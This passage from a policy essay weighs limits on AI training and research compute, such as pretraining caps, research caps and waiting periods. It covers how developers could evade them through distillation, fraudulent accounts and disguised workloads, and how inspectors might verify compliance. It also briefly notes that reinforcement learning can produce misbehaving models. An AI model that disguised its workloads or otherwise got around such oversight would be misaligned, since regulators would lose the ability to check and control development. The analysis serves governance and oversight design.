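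The more serious weakness is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Models trained with less compute are exempt, so a company could use them for AI research. At a sixfold yearly gain, methods improve 3.8-fold in nine months, so a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could match a nine-month-old one trained with 3.8 × 10^25. If a company's methods improved at twice that pace, the nine-month gain would be about 15-fold, and the exempt model could match one trained with almost 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used.

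With a 90-day wait, the same factors are only 1.6 and 2.4. The exemption therefore weakens long waiting periods the most, and those are the ones worth having. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it. They also worry that a company could avoid the cap by shifting its spending to smaller models, since only research on models above the threshold counts towards the $1 billion.

Developers could also get around the bill by outsourcing AI research. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. The developer could then buy the results or the start-up itself. A "uniform" waiting period, which covers customers as well as the developer, would close this gap, but the developer would have to recognise AI research among millions of requests. A narrower solution would be to treat research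 that a developer pays for or later acquires as the developer's own.

Developers would publish reports on their compute use, their models' abilities and how much employees say AI helps them. The bill doesn't require independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no power to audit developers before then. Developers could also choose how to count their operations, which would let them use the method that made their research share look smallest. Only the state's attorney general could sue. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too.

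Even so, the bill would put two useful tools into law. Lifland and colleagues think that, quite optimistically, it might gain a year or so. They also fear that April 2027 is too late, because one of them has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI that fully automates AI research, and the others' medians fall later that year. A state legislature could hardly move faster, and the timing would look much better if those forecasts turned out to be a year or two too early.

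### Objections

Häggström thinks the 14-day commitment is almost worthless. If six more generations of Claude lead to a system that Anthropic can no longer stop, six 14-day waits gain only 84 days, and even that assumes no other progress happens during the waits. The same calculation for Amodei's proposed law gives 360 to 540 days, but Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer period unless competitors do too. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do.

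Lifland replies more mildly that a 14-day restriction has a non-negligible effect and gives a company practice. Anthropic will have to decide which projects count as capabilities research, keep staff from using the best model, and find out who ignores the rule, all of which a regulator will need to know how to do. But Häggström's arithmetic is hard to dispute, and 14 days slows AI research very little.

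Another common objection is that an American limit would help Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months. They estimate that if the United States stopped altogether, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in America. American developers could speed up again if China came close. The group also argues that racing ahead may not preserve the lead of developers with poor security, because their best models may be stolen.

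This answer works well for a limit of some months but poorly for one of several years. By the group's own estimate, a cap that delays the most dangerous systems by a year already uses up much of the lead, and Scher and colleagues put the lead at only about six months. Also, if a waiting period applies only inside the developer, a foreign company with an account, or with a front company that has one, could use a new American model for AI research while its developer was still waiting. The developer could prevent this by delaying the release too, but it would then lose revenue and the public would lose early access.

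Limits on AI research can also slow safety research, since safety researchers use the same models to write code and run experiments. How much they slow it depends on the policy. In Dean and Larsen's example, the cap leaves almost three times as much compute for research that doesn't add capability. SB 27's waiting period lets developers use new models for safety immediately. A waiting period without that exception would leave safety researchers with older tools, though the models they have to study would also arrive more slowly. Published safety work also helps every developer, including those that would not have paid for it.

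IFP doubts that governments should slow AI progress yet, because nobody knows how much automated research will accelerate it, and slowing it may delay new medicines and economic growth. IFP would first identify which research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would step in only if a company crossed a threshold, and would then encourage it to move resources from those activities into serving users or making further automation safer. IFP accepts that even this "paced" progress might be much faster than today's.

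Its caution is a better argument against a cap than against a waiting period. A cap takes compute away from research at once, even if AI turns out to speed up research very little. In that case, a waiting period would do little harm, because a company that gets little help from its newest model can easily do without it for a few months.

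## How a limit at one stage moves activity to another

A developer barred from one kind of work still has its chips and staff, and will normally use them for work that is still legal. It can make up for a smaller training run with more reinforcement learning or more inference, and train on outputs it produced legally. It can also stockpile methods and models until the limit ends. A rule on one stage therefore achieves less than it seems to, and may make another stage more dangerous.

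### Trading training for inference

Developers can partly make up for a smaller training run by running the finished model for longer. In 2023, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* compared several techniques for doing this. As a rule of thumb, each technique cut either training or inference compute by a factor of about ten and raised the other by somewhat more than that. The tradeoff went much further for tasks with answers that a program can easily check, such as code that has to pass a test, where a developer could usefully spend up to a million times more compute on inference.

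MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that training and inference compute trade off at a similar rate in newer results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while one trained with 10^24 needed 1.6 million. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Inference compute rises by less than the token count because the weaker model uses less compute per token. If its developer made the tenfold cut in training compute by shrinking model size and training text by the same factor, the model has about a third as many parameters, and reaching the same score takes about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

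Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP prevents a developer from training the example model of 100 billion parameters, which takes 10^25. The developer instead trains a model with 32 billion parameters and compensates by having it generate longer answers. The example model would have used 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, while the smaller one uses about 9 × 10^14 for 14,400 tokens. The developer saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training, which is as much as the extra inference on about 13 billion answers would use. A chatbot with 500 million users who each ask five questions a day would reach that number in five days, while a research department that asks a million questions a day would need 35 years.

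A training cap therefore hampers a mass-market product much more than it hampers a company's internal use of its models, including for AI research. This estimate rests on one test of short questions, and MIRI notes that the trade between training and inference compute has limits. *Meek Models* likewise expects diminishing returns as inference compute grows.

A cap also changes which models developers want to build. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer that knows its inference budget in advance should train a smaller model on more text than the usual scaling rules recommend, and have it make more attempts at each problem. With 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion on 1.7 trillion, and each attempt would then use a fifth as much compute. But at four bits per weight, the smaller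 model takes up only 10 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card, so far more people could run it if its weights leaked.

Compute can also move from inference to training. If a government forbids the release of a model, the developer can use the chips it had set aside for customers on its next training run. It loses revenue, so it can't keep this up indefinitely, but a company with wealthy investors could do so for quite a while.

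### Moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's recent history shows how much progress a developer can make without much better pretraining, though no law restricted pretraining at the time. Apart from GPT-4.5, Mowshowitz attributes the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, says that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the model it started from (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). The company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. A pretraining cap would not have affected this work. The case also shows that a company can make large improvements without pretraining its own model, so governments may have more companies to supervise. Caputo (2025) warned that regulation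 would become more diffuse and complex once progress no longer depended on larger pretraining runs.

Reinforcement learning is a less compute-efficient substitute for pretraining. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a rollout of 10,000 tokens may get a single score. Ord discusses this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. He has also argued that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning. If so, a developer that moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning will also need more compute each time somebody uses the model.

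Ivanov's estimate that a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress may somewhat overstate the slowdown. It comes from a period when developers could put compute into both stages freely. Under a limit, they could move the compute they no longer used for pretraining to post-training. Post-training would then probably speed up, though by less than the extra compute might suggest.

#### Kaplan's objection

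Kaplan argues that this shift would be dangerous as well as inconvenient. A loss limit restrains only pretraining, so developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller pretrained models. He believes reinforcement learning is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. A limit meant to allow more time for safety could therefore lead to models that are about as capable and harder to trust.

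The first half of the argument is well supported. Models with equal losses can differ greatly in ability, and companies already spend heavily on reinforcement learning without any limit pushing them towards it.

The evidence that the shift would make models less safe is weaker. Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty training environments, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes as only one of the causes. Those incidents and OpenAI's prototype show that reinforcement learning can cause misbehaviour, but not how much more misbehaviour additional reinforcement learning would cause or whether better environments would prevent it. A good test would compare two equally capable models, one that gained more of its capability from pretraining and one that gained more from reinforcement learning.

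Researchers are only beginning to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. It describes the existing discussion as dominated by qualitative arguments. Kaplan's argument is one of these, and his employer would prefer a different rule, but the company has also had some of its own training environments go wrong.

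Larsen and colleagues reply that failing to cover post-training makes a loss limit incomplete, but doesn't by itself make it harmful. They think post-training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They would still adopt the limit because a working standard could later expand to cover post-training.

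This doesn't fully answer Kaplan's objection. If reinforcement learning is the riskier way to gain capability, a limit that omits it could be worse than no limit during the months or years before anyone extends it. It would be better to regulate reinforcement learning from the start, with inspections of training environments like those proposed for post-training. The objection strongly supports doing so, but it is only a weak reason to leave pretraining unlimited, because developers are expanding reinforcement learning anyway.

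### When outputs become training data

A developer can train a model on text that a model produced during inference, which is called synthetic data. In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes answers, and another model (the student) trains on those that pass a check. Generating synthetic data looks the same as serving a customer, and a law that permits inference usually permits this too.

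In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, made by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model, which then solved only 47%.

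The distillation also took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, R1 generated 4 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP because it uses 37 billion parameters per token. Training the student on them twice takes another 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The total is less than a fifth of the draft treaty's threshold for supervising training, and around a hundredth of what DeepSeek used to post-train R1 and its predecessor. A cap on post-training compute would have restricted R1 but not the student.

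A rival can do the same with a closed model by posing as a customer. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which could easily be ordinary use. An account on Anthropic's lowest paid tier could make that many requests in under 15 minutes. Limits on each account would do little against such a campaign, so a provider has to detect that thousands of accounts are connected. The accusation comes from a competitor, but it gives an idea of the scale a government should expect.

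A developer can also train on its own model's outputs. Dean and Larsen assume that 2% of compute goes to conversations the developer later trains on. At that share, a developer with 100,000 H100s that serves the example model at a tenth of the theoretical rate would collect about 35 billion tokens a day. In a year, that would be about three quarters as much text as the model saw in pretraining. Much of this text would be repetitive or useless, but the developer could select the best of it.

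Lifland and colleagues worry about another route around a customer minimum, in which a developer pays another company to generate synthetic data or rollouts. The work would count as serving a customer, and the developer could train on the scored results. To close both routes, they would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on anything they keep from customer use. They think interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh enough, but they would prefer auditors inside the companies. Dean and Larsen would have developers record whether the outputs of each inference batch are used in training.

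The EU's method of counting compute helps with synthetic data that a developer generates itself, because the compute used to generate the data counts toward the model's total. It works less well when the data comes from someone else's model. The developer training on that data may not know how much compute was used to generate it, and even an accurate figure would be small.

A complete ban on training with customer conversations would also harm safety. Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards in June by training a classifier to block a particular jailbreak, and real attacks are the best training data for such classifiers. A sensible ban would let developers use customers' conversations to train classifiers but not the main model.

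### What builds up behind a limit

A restriction may only delay progress, because developers can accumulate chips, methods or finished models that they aren't allowed to use and put them all to work when the restriction ends. Such a stock is usually called an overhang.

| Restriction | What builds up | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap on pretraining compute or loss** | Better methods that nobody may use in a larger or stronger model | One large run puts them to use, within months |
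| **Research compute cap or customer minimum** | Chips that serve customers or stand idle | Chips return to research within days, but the missed experiments still have to happen |
| **Waiting period** | Finished models that may not yet do AI research | The models can start the same day |

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates an overhang. In their model of a cap on general capabilities, if a government relaxes the cap or a company breaks it, capability grows very quickly for a while and may return close to its original trend. They expect a somewhat smaller overhang from Pachocki's loss limit, because post-training could continue while the limit was in place.

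A stockpile of unused methods is more troublesome than one of chips or model weights because methods are easier to move. A method may fit into a few pages of notes or an employee's memory, and a country that has not signed any agreement can obtain and use it. Chips are hard to steal in quantity. Model weights can be stolen, but they are large files kept in known places, which makes them easier to guard.

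Developers can also keep improving their methods under restrictions that seem total. During the temporary pause that Lifland and colleagues suggest, all compute would serve customers, but staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and a company could generate training data before the pause and use it afterwards. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raises a similar problem with limits on pretraining.

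The stock of methods developed under a cap on training runs may be smaller or larger than it looks. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A researcher confined to small runs might easily reject this design, and the cap would then have slowed progress. If the researcher keeps it, its full benefit will appear only after the cap ends, without anyone having planned for it.

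Unused chips become a bigger concern the longer an agreement lasts. Lifland and colleagues call them "dry tinder" and fear a very fast takeoff if a long international agreement collapses. AI 2040, their plan for such an agreement, therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". They consider it less important for a domestic limit, which they expect to end sooner.

### Whether a delay survives the catch-up

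Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. They add that this faster progress may never come, because governments might keep the limit or lift it gradually.

Suppose a government holds capability at today's level for 12 months, and developers then take three months to return to the old trend. From month 15 on, models are as capable as they would have been without the limit. The government has gained a year with today's models, but society then goes through 15 months' worth of progress in three months.

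That is a bad trade if a delay is more valuable later, as Lifland and colleagues themselves believe. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes a related objection to a pause, calling it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position.

A one-year restriction is more worthwhile if the government uses the year for work with lasting benefits, such as securing model weights, training inspectors or negotiating a treaty. It is also more worthwhile if developers can't catch up completely afterward, which depends on what was restricted. Suppose methods normally improve sixfold a year. If research continues at full speed under a pretraining cap, the next large run after the cap can use the whole sixfold gain. If the government also halves the speed of research, the gain is only 2.4-fold. Developers are then six months behind the old trend in methods, and moving chips back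 to research doesn't recover those months by itself.

So Larsen and colleagues' reply is strong for restrictions that slow research but fairly weak for a loss limit alone. They come close to accepting this when they also ask for limits on new pretraining methods. In either case, lifting the restriction gradually is the best protection. A government that relaxed a loss limit in small steps, and ran tests after each one, could spread those three months of catch-up over a year or more. It would have to resist pressure from every company that had a better model ready to train.

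### One developer under three regimes

The following example shows how these effects combine. A hypothetical developer has 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Most of its compute goes to making AI more capable. Three regimes restrict it:

- **Pretraining cap.** No pretraining run may use more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer does two a year.
- **Pretraining and post-training caps.** In addition, no post-training run may use more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer does about a dozen a year.
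- **Both caps and a research limit.** In addition, all work on capabilities together may use no more than 20% of the developer's compute.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. The shares for customers, safeguards and idle chips in the first and last columns follow Dean and Larsen's example, and the others are invented.

| Share of compute | No limits | Pretraining cap | Pretraining and post-training caps | Both caps and research limit |
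|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large pretraining runs** | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Post-training, including rollouts** | 20% | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| **Experiments, synthetic data and AI researchers** | 26% | 32% | 51% | 15% |
| **Customers** | 19% | 21% | 29% | 51% |
| **Safeguards and research that doesn't add capability** | 8% | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| **Idle** | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| **Yearly gain from better methods** | 6-fold | 7-fold | 11-fold | 4-fold |

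Under the pretraining cap alone, the developer puts 50% more compute into reinforcement learning. Its models start from weaker pretraining and go through much more of the training that worries Kaplan. Capabilities work still takes 64% of the developer's compute, down from 66% before the cap.

Adding the post-training cap stops this, but the chips have to go somewhere. The developer sells some of the computing time to customers and gives the rest to its researchers, who now have almost twice as much for experiments and AI assistants. The last row shows what this does to methods, by Tadepalli's formula:

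(51/26)^0.45 ≈ 1.35

Research goes 35% faster than it would with no law. Methods that would have improved sixfold in a year improve by a factor of 6^1.35, or about 11. After a year, a run at the pretraining cap of 10^25 FLOP produces a model that would have needed about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, compared with 6 × 10^25 without the speedup. The two caps still make the developer's next few models weaker, but their effect fades faster and they leave a larger overhang. If AI did all the research, the yearly gain would be around 34-fold.

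Under the research limit, the developer can use 15% of its compute for experiments, and methods improve about fourfold a year. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, who get more than twice as much as before. The developer could still serve them with small models that reason at length and try to train on their conversations, so the regime also needs the rules on data.

The middle column depends heavily on what the developer does with its spare chips. If it sold all the freed computing time to customers, research would keep its 26% share and methods would improve at the same rate as before. A company with more customers than it can serve might do that, but one that expects AI research to determine which company wins probably wouldn't. The calculation also depends on researchers being able to test new methods properly in small runs, which Davidson's example gives some reason to doubt.

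### Which limits to combine

The example suggests pairing any cap on training with a limit on research compute. The cap holds back the next model, and the research limit keeps developers from accumulating methods for a stronger one in the meantime. A waiting period differs from both because it restricts the newest models even when they use little compute. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks his preferred measurements would work well alongside such a period. They include tests of the finished model, so they would detect gains from reinforcement learning that a loss limit misses.

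Checks on customers also work better when combined with other rules. By themselves, they protect a closed model against some misuse but do little to prevent distillation through thousands of accounts. If providers shared records of suspicious accounts, and developers had to document where their training data came from, a rival would need to deceive both the provider and its own auditors. These measures don't help if the teacher model's weights are public, because the rival can then generate as many answers as it likes on its own chips.

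Leicht recommends three kinds of rule in sequence: limits on resources such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. He warns that resource limits are fairly easy to game. Safety standards also help with the overhang, since they give the government a reason to lift a limit on one developer and keep it on another. The limit on progress would then stop the first developer from using all its stored progress at once.

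Some combinations of limits mostly add administrative work. The minimums that Lifland and colleagues propose for customers and safety work leave a developer only 5% of its compute for everything else, so adding a 20% cap on research compute restricts nothing further and creates another set of accounts to audit. A strict compute cap and a strict loss limit on the same pretraining run are nearly as redundant. Whichever is tighter stops the run, and neither restricts reinforcement learning. Measuring loss is still useful under a compute cap because it shows how quickly the cap is becoming less effective.

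Tight limits on how much customers may use a model combine particularly badly with caps on training, because they take useful services away from the public and free up chips that the developer can give to its researchers. A government worried about AI research should want more of the chips to serve ordinary users. Limits on customers make sense when the danger is misuse of that particular model, but the government should then make sure that the freed chips don't move to research.

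Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to cap the existential risk that each company's operations create, whatever stage it comes from. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and the company would have to keep it below a maximum, for example 1% a month. A developer would then gain nothing by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning unless that was also safer. They admit that 1% is enormously high compared with the standards for aircraft, and that even this might be extremely hard to achieve. The estimates would also depend on judgement, so companies could pressure the assessors to change them, and a government could use them against a company it disliked. Limits on compute are cruder, but it is easier to show that a company has broken them.

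## Checking compliance when the same chips do all three

To show that a company has broken a limit on compute, a regulator has to know what the company used its chips for. The 3,200 H100s that pretrain the example model in 90 days could run reinforcement learning for the next three weeks and serve customers for the rest of the year, in the same building and with the same cables. An inspector therefore can't tell which of the three the chips were used for by counting them.

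Some chips may also be in data centres that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors can use meters, records and visits to establish what a known data centre is doing, but finding an unknown one takes customs data, informants and spies.

### How the workloads differ

An inspector can measure things such as traffic between chips and memory use without seeing the model or its data. In pretraining, all the chips work on one model and exchange changes to its weights at every step. When the chips serve customers, copies of the model run independently, and little except text goes in and out. Training also takes much more memory than inference, so the example model needs at least 20 H100s for training instead of three for inference.

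| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic between groups of chips** | Heavy at every step | Light during rollouts, heavy during updates | Light |
| **Memory for the example model** | About 1,600 GB | 200 GB per copy for rollouts, about 1,600 GB for updates | 200 GB per copy, plus the conversations |
| **Power draw** | High day and night, with short dips between steps | Changes between rollouts and updates | Rises and falls with customers' day |
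| **Duration** | Weeks or months | Hours to months | Indefinite |

Reinforcement learning is difficult to classify because a developer can generate the rollouts in one room and update the weights in another. The rollout room then looks like a chatbot service that receives new weights unusually often. To be sure which it is, an inspector has to find out whether the generated text goes to customers or back into training.

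*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that automatic classifiers could use power draw, memory traffic and the user's identity to spot forbidden experiments. Tang and colleagues tested a similar idea in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), for which they recorded thousands of jobs on a university supercomputer. Entrants had to identify which type of neural network each job was training from about a minute of readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Simple statistical methods did far better than chance, but the supercomputer's users were not trying to disguise their jobs.

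An honest operator's long training run should be easy to recognise, because an inspector can take many readings. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and checks a rack of chips once an hour. If its errors are independent, the chance that it is wrong in at least half of a day's readings is less than one in a million. But a disguised workload would produce the same error every hour, so more readings wouldn't help. High accuracy on honest jobs is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would detect disguised ones.

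Cloud companies have more information than an inspector with a power meter, since they can connect several jobs to one customer. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study developers who split or alter their workloads to stay below a legal threshold. They base a detection method on what cloud companies can realistically observe and conclude that it would probably work.

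Scher points out that most plausible rules on research are harder to check than a simple ban on training. A forbidden experiment and a permitted one may look identical on the chips because they differ only in what the researcher wants to learn.

### What was ready in 2025

Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of methods like these in July 2025. A high rating means a method faces no technological hurdles, medium means it needs significant work, and low means it lacks even a working prototype.

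| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| **Periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres** | High |
| **Restrictions at the data centre**, such as remote switches, connection limits and classifying workloads from outside measurements | High |
| **Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres** | Medium |
| **Inference-only hardware** | Medium |
| **Auditors inside AI companies** | Medium |
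| **Controls built into chips** | Low |
| **Software that monitors or restricts workloads** | Low |
| **Automated auditors**, meaning AI systems that monitor AI development | Low |

The high rating for restrictions at the data centre covers both cutting the power to a building, which is easy, and recognising a disguised workload inside it, which is still a research problem. Later work on connection limits also makes the rating look too high.

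### Registers and inspections

Inspectors need to know where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) examines checks on exported chips that governments could introduce within about a year under existing laws. It borrows ideas from nuclear inspections and banking. Once chips are in a registered building, inspectors can count them, install cameras and return without warning.

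The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips, mainly to tell whether they are training new models or running existing ones. Meanwhile, the treaty's members would develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips, so that the chips could be used for more kinds of work with fewer visits from inspectors.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a way to check large training runs before they begin. The developer notifies its government or an international body, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notification before giving access. This resembles the customer checks discussed for inference, but applies to buyers of computing power instead of users of a model. It doesn't help when a developer owns its data centres or rents them in a country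 without the rule.

A register of only AI developers would also miss most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A government that wants to rule out a large secret run therefore needs records from everyone else who owns chips as well.

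### Limits on connections

A government could also make training impractical by limiting how fast chips can communicate. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes two versions. In the simpler one, inspectors replace the high-speed network between server racks, which carries around 400 gigabytes a second, with cables that carry about 100 megabytes a second. In the stricter one, they attach devices to the cables to check that each rack sends and receives no more than 100 kilobytes a second.

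The stricter limit comes from an estimate of what a text service needs. In late 2025, Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. If a rack holds the equivalent of 100 H100s, each rack handled about 6,000 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes of text, a second. The limit therefore allows ordinary chatbots and coding agents, but not services that produce a lot of video.

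By the usual method, each training step of the example model involves exchanging 200 gigabytes of changes to the weights. That takes half a second at 400 gigabytes a second, 33 minutes at 100 megabytes a second and 23 days at 100 kilobytes a second. A training run has many thousands of steps, so even the simpler limit of 100 megabytes a second would stop it.

Clymer nevertheless thinks current prototypes would probably be ineffective, because developers have training methods that need much less communication, and reinforcement learning needs little. Limits on communication between racks would also still allow training within a single rack. A rack equivalent to 100 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's ceiling, in less than ten months.

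Clymer believes that stricter measures could gain at least a year of delay if governments introduced them early enough. Inspectors could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that no hidden work builds up there. They could also require proof that the declared inference accounts for most of the chips' computation or memory, or re-run samples of the output with high accuracy. Clymer first doubted that anyone could develop these measures at short notice, but later became more optimistic and expected prototypes of some within months. The estimate of a year assumes that people are still doing most of the research, and powerful AI might find training methods that work within the limits much sooner.

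### Inference-only chips

To stop chips from training models efficiently, a manufacturer might leave out the fast connections or some of the memory that training needs. Companies such as Groq have designed chips specifically for inference, but their goal was to make inference fast and cheap. That is much easier than making training impractical for an owner who wants to do it.

Inference-only chips would let inspectors largely go back to counting chips. If a company had 100,000 inference-only chips and 1,000 ordinary H100s, inspectors would only need to watch the H100s closely. Together, the H100s could perform about 10^24 FLOP a month, however many inference-only chips the company had.

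Even if the inference-only chips generated all the rollouts, the ordinary chips would limit the pace of reinforcement learning, because they would have to run the updates, which take about three quarters of the arithmetic in a simple version of the loop. But that share varies between methods, and a developer would have a strong reason to reduce it.

Clymer's connection limits are an attempt to get a similar result with the chips that data centres already have.

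### Controls built into chips

A chip could also report what it is doing or block certain work. Protected environments already on sale can cryptographically sign a record of the software they run, which provides a basis for this. A stronger version might let inspectors confirm that a run used less than 10^24 FLOP without seeing the model.

The best evidence of progress since 2025 is a test at Google, described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety questions, but Google didn't want to hand over the weights and AVERI didn't want Google to see the questions. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted weights and questions went into a protected environment on Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

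This goes beyond the "low" rating for parties willing to cooperate, because a working system now exists. But the test checked a model's answers and did not limit or classify a data centre's work. Google also owned the hardware, so the result depends on the chip's protection holding against its owner. The UN board warns that such protection is unlikely to withstand everything a state could try.

Experts disagree widely about whether hardware could ever be good enough for rival states. According to the UN board, the most optimistic estimate is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it's impossible. A good design would then have to reach a large enough share of the world's chips. If governments want such controls around 2030, manufacturers have to start on them now.

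### Re-running samples

Inspectors can check a developer's records by repeating some of the work. The developer logs each request and the model that answered it. Inspectors choose some entries at random, run the same prompts through the same model and compare the outputs. If 1% of the entries are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the example model, generating 300 answers of 10,000 tokens each takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 25 minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation.

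The comparison isn't exact, because chips may add and round numbers in a slightly different order each time, which sometimes makes the model pick a different token. In current prototypes, these harmless differences come to about 1%. Clymer worries that this margin could hide forbidden work. A commenter answers that the 1% applies to individual tokens, so an answer from a different model would differ in far more of them and stand out. That seems right if inspectors compare whole answers, though they would also have to consider how unlikely each differing token is. Developers can remove most of the differences by making inference fully repeatable. An early attempt added 60% overhead, but DeepSeek has since reported doing it with very little loss of speed.

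*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check training by repeating part of it. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and inspectors re-run the training between two saved copies to see whether they get the same result. Repeating a thousandth of the example model's training takes 10^22 FLOP, or about seven hours on 1,000 H100s.

These checks show only that the logged work is genuine. A developer could accurately log half its chips' work and omit the rest, so inspectors also need to know how much work the chips could have done. To re-run the logged work, they also need the model's weights. A domestic auditor could re-run it inside the developer's building, but a foreign government is unlikely to get the same access.

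### A compute account for each company

Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies account for their compute somewhat as they account for money. They designed the scheme for research compute caps, which limit a total, so auditors don't have to recognise each workload from outside. It has four steps:

1. **Log.** The company records the chip-hours of every workload, with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research entries link to the code and data, to any AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs the job started. Inference entries give the model, the number of tokens and, unless the customer has an agreement that the company keeps no data, the transcript.
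2. **Classify.** The company converts the chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and people then decide which workloads advance capabilities, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
3. **Publish.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its method and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities. A random draw selects these, with larger projects more likely to come up.
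4. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen sort compute use into six categories: serving customers, safeguard classifiers, internal inference, research that advances capabilities, research that doesn't, and idle compute. Internal inference includes rollouts, tests and the company's own coding agents. They divide it by purpose, so rollouts that make a model more capable count towards the cap without anyone having to decide whether they are training. But an inspector enforcing a separate limit on post-training would have to go back to the log and add the rollouts to the right run.

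Dean and Larsen consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about work done on compute outside the company's accounts and capabilities research under another label, partly because both can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. The estimate is untested, since no company has yet run the scheme under a binding cap.

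If the 6% error means 6% of all the company's compute, a developer that reports 20% for capabilities might use 26%. The cap would still force a large cut from the 66% in the example. But for a developer with 100,000 H100s, 6% is about 2 million chip-hours every two weeks, or 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is almost three times the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run. Auditors can therefore use a published account to verify a cap on the company's total research, but they would have to check individual runs to enforce the treaty's limits.

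### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's figures from September 2026 partially provide such an account. EconoTimes reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of July. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure effort.

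That percentage excludes the chips that serve customers, which account for less than a third of the computing bill in the stock market filing that Downing describes. If research took about two thirds of all compute, safety work took about 4% of the total. Dean and Larsen's imaginary developer uses the same share for research that doesn't add capability, though their strict definition of such research may not match Anthropic's.

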